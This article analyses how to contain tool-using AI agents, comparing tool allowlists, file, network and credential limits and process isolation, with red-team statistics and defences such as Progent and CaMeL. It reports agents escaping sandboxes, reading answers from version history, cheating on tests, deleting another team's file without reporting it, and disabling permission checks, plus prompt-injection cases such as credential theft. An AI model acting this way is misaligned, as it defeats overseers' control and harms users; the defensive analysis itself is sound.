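# Which Limits Best Contain Tool-Using AI Agents: Tools, Files, Network, Credentials and Process Isolation

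## How tool-using agents act and the five limits placed on them

An AI agent is a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal," a definition that Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) borrow from the programmer Simon Willison in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. People use agents to develop software, configure systems and manage calendars and office work. These jobs require access to files, accounts and networks, and an agent can do real damage with that access if an attacker misleads it or it oversteps by itself.

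Developers respond by restricting the tools an agent may call, the files it may touch, the network addresses it may reach, and the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) it may use. They also isolate the processes it starts from the rest of the machine. These five limits work at different points, as the following example shows.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program's date function, which fails on 29 February. The request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools with the arguments each one takes. From this prompt the model produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to run a command, read a file or use a service. Here it requests the file that contains the date function.

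The harness, not the model, reads the file from disk. It adds the contents to the prompt and queries the model again. The model then requests a change to two lines, and then a run of the test suite. The harness makes the change, runs the tests and adds their output to the prompt. If a test fails, the model can request another change. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user without another tool call.

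Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that a single user request could trigger hundreds of tool calls. In Bolin's example, the model reads a file through a general shell tool, which runs whatever command the model writes. The same tool can therefore read a file or run any program, depending on its arguments, which makes it harder to permit one and forbid the other.

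Users can also add tools that the agent's maker never wrote. Many do so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside data and tools. The application sends a server the name of a tool and its arguments. For example, the sample call in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post of July names a tool called "search" and passes it the query "otters". The same post puts downloads of the protocol's main software kits at close to half a billion a month. The Model Context Protocol specification tells implementers to treat tools as arbitrary code execution and states that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles. The protocol's rules for tools leave input validation and access control to each server.

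### Where each limit applies

| Limit | Point in the bug fix | What the limit settles |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model requests a file, an edit or a test run | Whether the harness executes this tool with these arguments |
| Files | The harness or a test opens, changes or deletes a file | Which folders the agent can read, and which it can write to |
| Process isolation | The harness starts the test suite | What the tests, and every program they start, can reach on the machine |
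| Network | A test tries to download a missing package | Which outside addresses the traffic can reach |
| Credentials | The agent uploads the finished fix to a code-hosting service | What the service lets the holder of this token do |

Of the five limits, only the tool limit acts on the tool call itself. Once the test suite is running, its code, which may well include lines the agent has just written, opens files and network connections without another tool call or any involvement from the model or the harness. Limits on that code have to be enforced in the operating system or on the network path. The code-hosting service applies the credential limit on its own machines, so that limit holds even if the agent has complete control of the computer it runs on.

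### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, sorts the risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attack.

User misuse includes both malice and carelessness. The user who asks for the bug fix might tell the agent to skip a safety check that is in the way, or to run a destructive command that the user doesn't understand.

Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have escaped a sandbox (an environment that restricts what the code inside it can reach) to finish a task, and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic is not sure this problem will shrink as models improve, because more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

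External attack includes conventional attacks on the harness and its supporting software, as well as prompt injection, which is peculiar to agents. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes this as social engineering, in which a third party misleads the model much as a phishing email misleads a person. The attack works because the loop adds each tool result to the same prompt that holds the user's request, and lecture slides from UT Austin describe the request and the attacker's text as "the same kind of tokens" to the model. In the bug fix, the planted text could be in a comment in the source file or in the documentation of a package the project depends on.

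Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, call this indirect injection because the attacker controls material that the agent processes, whereas in direct injection the attacker is the person typing. Filtering offers limited protection against either. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares spotting a well-made injection to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The company had already conceded, in a statement that Fortune (2025) quoted, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

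The three sources are less distinct in practice. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prepared prompt. The prompt included a step, listed among routine setup steps, that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee pasted it in, and the agent complied. This is hard to classify as either user misuse or an external attack, because the instruction came from an attacker but the user entered it. A defence based on detecting departures from the user's wishes would therefore have missed it.

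A block on outgoing traffic to unknown addresses would have stopped the theft without anyone having to answer that question. This is the main attraction of limits outside the model. Anthropic points out that if a credential never enters the agent's environment, nobody can extract it from there, whether the attempt began with a user, an attacker or the model itself. Employers already limit their staff this way. OpenAI gives the example of a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie and some of the lies to succeed, so its software caps the amount any one customer can get back, which limits losses from both honest mistakes and fraud.

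### Enforced limits and trained tendencies

Developers can also train the model to refuse harmful requests and ignore planted instructions, and they can write rules into its prompt. These measures change how likely the model is to request a harmful action, but the action remains available. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source assistants that run on users' own machines and load instruction files at startup. They point out that any security rules in these files work only through the model, so text that arrives later can override them.

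Suppose a model follows only one planted instruction in a thousand, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so assuming independence understates the risk. By contrast, a process with no route to the network can't connect, however many times it tries.

That certainty has drawbacks. When an enforced limit has a flaw, it tends to fail just as consistently. Anthropic found that mature components held in its products, while some of the software it had built around them did not. Enforced limits also can't distinguish good uses of a permission from bad ones. The permission an agent needs to change the date function also lets it ruin the function. A model with sound judgement can tell a repair from sabotage, so the advantages of enforced limits are no argument against training.

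Being "outside the model" is also a matter of degree. Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user, the tools as system calls, and the harness as the kernel, the core program that controls what all other programs may do. A real kernel runs at a higher privilege than the programs it controls. Pirch and colleagues examined four assistants, and in all of them the checks on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text, so anything that takes over that code may be able to tamper with the checks. Approval prompts and monitoring models are also outside the agent's model, but they depend on a person's attention or a second model's judgement, which makes them more like a trained tendency than a hard barrier.

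### Least privilege and complete mediation

Most of the thinking behind these limits is half a century old. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles for computers with many users, and two of those principles apply directly to agents.

Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. For the bug fix, that might mean only access to one project folder and permission to run the tests, with no access to email or the customer database. The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program because the agent chooses its steps as it goes. Someone has to set the privileges before anyone knows which files the repair will involve, which makes it tempting to grant more than the job needs.

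Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, during startup and recovery as well as in normal running. A check that covers most routes may give little protection, since an attacker can use one of the others. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox, for example, applies only to its built-in shell tool, while tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own restrictions. An added file-reading tool might therefore be able to open a folder that the shell cannot. Pirch and colleagues describe a similar gap in IronClaw, an assistant whose designers made security a main goal. IronClaw runs tools in a sandbox when the agent calls them directly, but not when the call passes through an MCP server.

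### Five kinds of harm

Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into releasing information without authorisation, modifying it without authorisation, and denying its use to people entitled to it. These categories cover most of what can go wrong with stored data, but an agent also acts on its own machine and at remote services, so the list for agents has to be longer.

- Theft of private data: source code, customer records or passwords reach someone who should not have them. The agent often needs to read this material for its task, so the difficulty lies in letting it read without letting it send. Saltzer and Schroeder called this problem confinement.
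- Destruction or alteration of the user's own data: the agent deletes, overwrites or quietly corrupts files, databases or version history. Work that the user has not yet saved anywhere else is the most exposed.
- Misuse of the user's authority at connected services: the agent sends messages, approves code or spends money in the user's name. The credential is genuine, so the service complies.
- Attacks on outsiders: the agent uses its machine as a base for breaking into, or disrupting, systems that belong to people with no part in the task.
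- Takeover of the host or lasting presence on it: code that the agent runs gains control of the machine beyond its own environment, or leaves something behind that takes effect after the session ends. That something need not be a program. Anthropic warns of planted instructions that land in an agent's memory files and load again each time it starts.

One incident can involve several of these. For example, stealing a password is a theft of private data, and logging in with it is a misuse of authority.

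Each of the five limits works better against some of the five harms than others, so ranking the limits by general strength would mean little without specifying the harm. An agent with no network connection can still delete the whole project, and one that cannot write to any file can still send an email if it has the right token.

Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do, and calls the most damage possible with the agent's access its blast radius. Better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, while wider access keeps enlarging the blast radius. To compare the five limits fairly, it helps to assume that the model's judgement has already failed. This assumption is pessimistic for a merely careless agent, which seldom takes the worst action available. It is about right for a hijacked agent, which follows the instructions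 of an attacker who is looking for that action. The question for a developer is then which limit most reduces the worst-case damage, and for which harm.

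## How often agents are hijacked or overstep

The best current models rarely follow planted instructions, and some of them rarely overstep on their own. Whether a developer should plan around a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts depends on how many attempts there are and how much harm one failure can do.

### Frequency times damage

Over any period of use,

expected harm = N × p × D

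where N is the number of occasions on which the agent could fail (the hostile documents it reads, say), p is the chance that it fails on any one of them, and D is the average damage per failure. The blast radius is the highest value D can take. Model training lowers p, and enforced limits lower the ceiling on D. The division isn't perfectly clean: an agent that can't browse the open web also meets fewer hostile pages, so a network limit lowers N as well.

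If an agent reads 10,000 hostile documents and has a 0.1% chance of obeying each one, the expected number of hijacks is ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance of no hijacks is less than one in 20,000. If each hijack can ruin only a disposable copy of some test data, worth $100, the expected loss is at most $1,000. With the same model and attacks, but access to a customer database through which each hijack can do up to $1 million of damage, the expected loss is at most $10 million.

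A large company's agents could plausibly meet 10,000 hostile prompts. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a report by the security firm Check Point, which found that its detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. At that rate, agents that handle a million prompts would meet about 10,000 hostile ones. Some hostile text is on ordinary websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. However, detections can include false alarms, and most planted text is probably cruder than what professional testers write, so ten hijacks may be too high an estimate for this kind of traffic.

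Hijacks can also cluster, which the average doesn't show. An attacker can send the same text to 10,000 inboxes. If the text has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working in every inbox and otherwise works in none, the expected number of hijacks is still ten, but the bad case is 10,000 at once. For a company that could not survive the bad case, the limit on how much damage each hijack can do matters more than the average.

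### What red teams measured

Most public figures on p come from red teams, people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The security startup Gray Swan runs many of these tests and pays outsiders to take part. Its relaunched contest offers $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The company also uses attacks from its contests in its benchmarks, fixed tests it can run on each new model.

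Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes a 2025 public red-teaming exercise in which attackers succeeded against all 50 agents tested, which came from ten laboratories. The attacks produced 60,000 policy violations, about one for every 25 chats, and between 15% and 50% of attacks also worked on other models.

Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* describes a competition with a stricter test of success, in which an attack counted only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Over three weeks, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. About 3% (8,648) succeeded. Agents may have carried out harmful actions in a larger share of attempts, since attacks the user would have noticed didn't count.

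By May 2026 the best models resisted attacks much better. Anthropic reported that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what has failed. These figures come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which covers 19 scenarios, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of results for another Claude model.

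If each of 100 independent attempts had a 0.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.999^100). Adaptive attackers should succeed more often than that, yet the measured figure is lower. Rounding could explain the whole gap, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1% and give about 5.4% over 100 attempts. The older Claude Opus 4.5 is a better test because its rates are higher. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% for ten and 99% for 100, and rounding can't explain that difference.

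A likely explanation is that some scenarios are much weaker than others. If 18 of 19 scenarios were unbreakable and one gave way 1.9% of the time, the average single-attempt rate would be 0.1%. After 100 attempts, the weak scenario would have broken with a probability of about 85%, but the average over all 19 would be only about 4.5%. If every scenario broke 0.1% of the time, that average would be 9.5%. A lower figure may therefore mean that most deployments are safer than the average suggests and a few are much less safe, not that persistence is useless. A developer can't easily tell which kind they are running.

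Results for newer models are harder to line up because the tests differ:

- **Anthropic.** In coding tasks with 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive injections succeeded 0.41% of the time against the June 2026 model, compared with 2.09% for its predecessor Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September, calls that model the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection.
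- **OpenAI.** GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness to direct injection but 97.13% for indirect injection in October, as Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports. That leaves nearly three failures in a hundred for the kind of attack that arrives in documents and web pages.
- **Google.** PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is by its makers' account the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such attacks, but one success is enough to show that a clean score elsewhere didn't mean immunity.

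These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the three companies, because a rate depends heavily on who is attacking and by what route. In a November 2026 contest listed on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 people succeeded at all, but they averaged more than 130 breaks each. The messages came from users, so the contest provides little direct evidence about planted text, but it shows that an average over all participants can greatly understate what a skilled attacker achieves.

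The attack route can matter even more. When Anthropic reran the prompt from its February phishing exercise, Claude sent out the cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The success rate against one company's agents can be 0.1% for one kind of attack and 96% for another.

### Overstepping without an attacker

Gray Swan also measures reward hacking, which means getting a task marked as done by cheating. The test puts each of 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the scenarios.

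| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, about the same as a model that cheats occasionally in all 25.

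The 62.8% figure doesn't estimate how often agents do harm, because it combines cheating that is harmful in itself with cheating that may not be. Faisal describes an agent that was assigned to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. An agent that edits its own test score, by contrast, may damage only the reliability of the result.

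Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the argument that minor cheating is a warning sign of more serious problems. InternetUA mentions some evidence for a link, in research Anthropic published in August, where models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But nobody has shown how to estimate the rate of deleted databases from a cheating rate, and the two may not even be correlated.

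Reports from ordinary use give a rough idea of severity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model sorted them, and nobody has verified the events. About 79% involved no real damage or a recoverable loss, while 121 complaints, or 3.4%, involved irreversible or critical harm. Of all the complaints, 622 involved destructive actions and 49 involved misuse of credentials. People are more likely to post about a wiped disk than a needless edit, so the true share of severe cases is probably lower. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses a narrower test and lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, 25 of which also involved some deception. Neither collection gives a rate, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

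Anthropic's September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and occasionally launched other agents with the checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or fewer than 100 per million. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task.

Test results and monitoring figures can both miss things. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the model that reviews the transcripts may overlook some cases. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators linked the model's internal awareness of being tested to a choice it made. Anthropic's system card gives little indication of whether that awareness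 made the model's behaviour look better or worse.

Telling agents to follow the rules reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under the warnings. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own infrastructure, which matters for containment because that infrastructure is what confines the agents.

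### Whether better models can replace limits

Hijack rates are falling fast. In Gray Swan's tests, the single-attempt rate fell from 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 0.1% for Opus 4.7, nearly fiftyfold if the tests are comparable. Hard limits take up time every day and block useful work, so if models keep improving at this pace, the limits might soon do more harm than they prevent.

This argument works well for an agent with little access. If a hijack can cost at most $100, ten hijacks may cost less than a month of an engineer's time. But against an attacker who keeps trying, the more relevant figure is the success rate after 100 attempts, which fell only about elevenfold, from 63% to 5–6%. D also rises as p falls. By the time of its May 2026 post, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.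 If a company responds to better models by granting access that could do fifty times the damage, a fiftyfold drop in p leaves the expected harm unchanged.

Capability can also raise D. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute warned that the consequences of cheating could grow even if models cheat no more often, because a more capable model may find methods that do more harm and are harder to detect.

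A very low hijack rate is also hard to prove. In the database example, cutting the expected loss from $10 million to $1,000 through the model alone would require a hijack rate of one in ten million. Testers would need about 30 million independent attempts without a single success to show a rate that low with 95% confidence. Gray Swan's November contest had 5.7 million attempts, and even 30 million would cover only the kinds of attack that the testers had thought of. Removing the agent's access to the database caps that loss at once, and an administrator can test whether the agent's credentials still open it. That test could miss a hidden route to the same data, but finding such a route is easier than proving that a model will almost never be hijacked.

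## Tool allowlists and approval prompts

Tool limits apply earlier than the other four limits, before a tool call runs. When the model requests a tool call, the harness can execute it, refuse it or hold it for someone's approval. How much damage this prevents depends mostly on how much a single permitted tool can do.

### How a harness checks a tool call

Take an agent that answers customers' billing questions. It has three tools, which look up an invoice, send an email and issue a refund. After reading a complaint and the invoice, the model requests a refund of $40. A careful harness then goes through five steps:

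1. It looks up the tool's name. If the developer hasn't allowed a refund tool, the call ends here.
2. It checks the form of the arguments, here an invoice number and a positive amount.
3. It compares the call with its policy, a list of rules about which tools the agent may call with which arguments. One rule might allow refunds only up to the value of the invoice.
4. If the policy requires approval, it shows the request to a person and waits.
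5. It executes the call and adds the result to the prompt. If the call failed an earlier step, the harness adds an error message instead, so that the model can try something else.

A policy's default for unmatched calls matters as much as its rules. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a policy checker that tries the forbidding rules first, then the allowing rules, and blocks any call that no rule matches. If unmatched calls went through, the developer would have to think of every harmful call in advance.

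The developer of the billing agent can limit refunds in three ways. Removing the refund tool stops the agent from issuing any refund, however persuasive an attacker is, but staff then have to issue them all. Restricting the tool's arguments to $50 per refund lets the agent keep handling small refunds. A hijacked agent could still issue a thousand undeserved refunds and lose $50,000, so the harness also needs to cap the total. Requiring a person to approve anything above $50 keeps large refunds possible, but how safe this is depends on how carefully that person reads each request.

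A tool policy can be described by the set of calls that the harness will run without approval, where a call is a tool with particular arguments. Removing a tool removes all its calls from the set, and restricting its arguments removes some of them. An approval rule also removes calls from the set, but lets a person approve them one at a time. Shi and colleagues call a new policy a narrowing if its set contains only calls that were in the old one, and treat any other change as an expansion.

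### General and narrow tools

A short list of allowed tools can still permit nearly everything. If the only entry is a shell, the agent can run any command that its account is allowed to run on the machine. It can delete the project, read a password file or start a program that sends email, because the allowlist checks only the tool's name.

Restricting arguments helps less for a tool that runs commands than for one that issues refunds, because the text of a command often doesn't determine what it will do. A rule that allows Python lets the agent run any program it can write in Python. Even a tool that takes no arguments and only runs the project's tests can run arbitrary code if the agent can edit the tests.

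Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for the shell.

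In its default mode, Claude Code asks before running a command that it recognises as deleting the working folder, even if the user's rules allow the command. But the check works only on commands it recognises, and Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes it as "a permission gate, not a sandbox". The guide refers developers who want a firm limit to operating-system file rules.

Narrow tools are an effective limit on what an agent can do. Suppose an agent needs sales figures from a company database. If its query tool connects through a read-only account, no query can delete a record, because the database rejects changes from that account. The agent could still read customer records it doesn't need. A tool that accepts only a region and a month prevents that too. With 20 regions and 120 months, it permits 2,400 different calls, and the developer can say what each one returns.

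Anthropic observes that developers can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change live data. Pirch and colleagues recommend narrow interfaces for file writes, network access and the use of credentials, instead of unrestricted commands. With narrow interfaces, though, someone has to build another tool for each new kind of question. A coding agent's jobs vary too much for that, so it usually gets a shell, and containment then depends mostly on file, network and credential limits and process isolation.

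### Tool filters and argument policies

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark that most later experiments on tool limits use. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank, and includes 97 ordinary tasks. Each of its 629 security cases pairs one of these tasks with an attacker's goal, which the researchers plant in content the agent will read.

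AgentDojo tested a tool filter as a defence against prompt injection. Before the agent sees any outside content, the model picks the tools that the task needs, and the harness removes the rest. An agent that has to summarise emails, for example, keeps the tool for reading them but loses the tool for sending them. The filter reduced the share of cases in which a GPT-4o agent carried out the attacker's goal from about 58% to 7.5%. It also raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 50.0% to 56.3%. A task counts as completed only if the attack had no side effects, which helps explain the increase.

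The benchmark favors the filter because many cases pair a read-only task with an attack that has to change or send something. In 17% of cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. For example, an agent that pays bills needs a payment tool, which can also be used to pay the attacker. The filter also fails when the agent can't tell which tools it will need until it has read something.

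The filter did much worse for users in a later test. *PromptArmor* (2025), a paper on a different defence, reports that attacks succeeded only 0.8% of the time against the filter, but the agent completed just 18.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 64.3% without a defence. The filter probably removed tools that the tasks needed, which would stop both the attacks and the tasks.

Progent, Shi and colleagues' system, addresses the payment problem by checking a tool call's arguments as well as the tool's name. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out an emailed to-do list. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the policy expands to allow the reading and posting tools, then restricts posting to that account. One of those emails contains a planted instruction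 to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the harness blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

Writing such rules by hand for every request is impractical, so a language model drafts and updates them. Planted text might fool that model too, so Progent checks each update with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If the solver finds that the new policy would allow any call the old one blocked, the update needs approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed it.

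On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. In these tests, the approver accepted every proposed expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the policies, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. The model wrote the first draft of the policy before the agent had read anything untrusted, and that draft reduced the rate to 2.5% without any updates. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that only steered the agent towards a different hotel. Booking a hotel was part of the task, so a policy that allowed the task would also allow the attacker's choice of hotel.

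### Planning before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) explains the design and extends it. One model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and it writes a complete program from them. A second model, which has no tools, handles untrusted content when the program needs, for example, a summary. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and checks each tool call against the policy before making it.

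Suppose the program reads a table of job applicants, summarises it and sends the summary to Julie. Text planted in the table may distort the summary, but it can't add a second recipient, because the first model finished writing the program before anything read the table.

This separation protects the sequence of calls but not the data that passes through them, so CaMeL also needs policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policies off, and in one category 138 of 141 attacks succeeded against one of the models. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but task completion fell sharply. In one task, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, so whoever had written the file could again choose which tools the agent called.

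*SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL and Progent with a newer defence of the same name. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent and SecureClaw each completed 59. SecureClaw let through 20 fewer attacks than Progent, so Progent let through at least 20 (3.2%), well above the 1.0% its developers measured. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL and Progent to run them, which may have reduced their performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's original results much more favourably, with task performance comparable to that of an undefended agent.

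| Test on AgentDojo | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | None | about 58% | 50.0% |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | Tool filter | 7.5% | 56.3% |
| *PromptArmor* | None | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| *PromptArmor* | Tool filter | 0.8% | 18.8% |
| *SecureClaw* | Progent | at least 3.2% | 53.6% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0% | 31.0% |

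CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models, but these models are also less vulnerable without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without policies on five models. On 112 professional tasks, it lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work, the undefended attack success rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1, 1.5% for Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. Losing 13 points of task completion to remove a risk of 1.5% or less seems hard to justify for an agent with little access. It seems easier to justify where one successful attack would be ruinous, particularly as the attacks tested didn't adapt to the defence.

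In the same experiments, 0.2% of attacks still succeeded with CaMeL on every agent. In each case, one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, which treated the text as coming from its user. The 2026 successor, multi-CaMeL, sends such text through a separate channel that the second agent's planning model does not read. No attack succeeded against it in 949 cases per model. On the professional tasks, it lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports near-perfect security and no loss of completed tasks for its own system, RANDORI.

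AgentDojo probably makes planning ahead look easier than it is. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer's screen, the average plan has 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. *AgentDyn* (2026) set tasks that change as the agent works. An undefended GPT-4o agent completed about half of them under attack, and every defence added to it sharply reduced that rate. Most of those defences had kept completion above 50% on AgentDojo.

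### What people catch when asked

Approval prompts let a person decide on an agent's actions as they come up, rather than in advance. When Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) appeared, Claude Code could read files by default but needed approval to change anything or run most commands. Users accepted about 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%.

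If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would accept 97%, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers on real projects may do better. Low stakes explain the decline within a session less easily, and the decline fits what security researchers call approval fatigue.

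Phone users behaved similarly. In 2012, Android listed an app's permissions once, at installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Felt and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app, and only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. An agent's prompt is more specific because it shows the command about to run, and Claude Code's users are mostly programmers who can read it. But a programmer may see dozens of prompts in a day, while a phone user saw the permissions screen once per app. Pirch and colleagues expect agent permissions to have the same problems as mobile permissions, including users who grant too much.

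Asking users for approval less often should help. Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox to Claude Code that lets commands write inside the project folder and blocks network access by default. Commands that stay within these limits no longer need approval, and Anthropic found that this cut the number of prompts by 84%. A session with 50 prompts would have 8 instead. Judging by the testers' results, that might keep a user's catch rate near 17% rather than 5%, though 17% is still poor. The sandbox helps more by confining the commands that nobody reads.

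People may also judge bigger decisions more carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This is weak evidence about safety, because a user can reject a plan just for being a clumsy way to fix the program.

### Automatic approval

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's non-enterprise plans have started in auto mode, where a second model handles most approvals. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo, are approved immediately. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the second model. Auto mode also suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results or the agent's explanations, so planted text can't reach it directly and the agent can't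 persuade it to approve an action.

Anthropic tested the approver on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what a user wanted. It missed about 17% of them, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. A wrong block usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness prompts the user.

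In the experiment with paid testers, the approver blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped 6 that the approver allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

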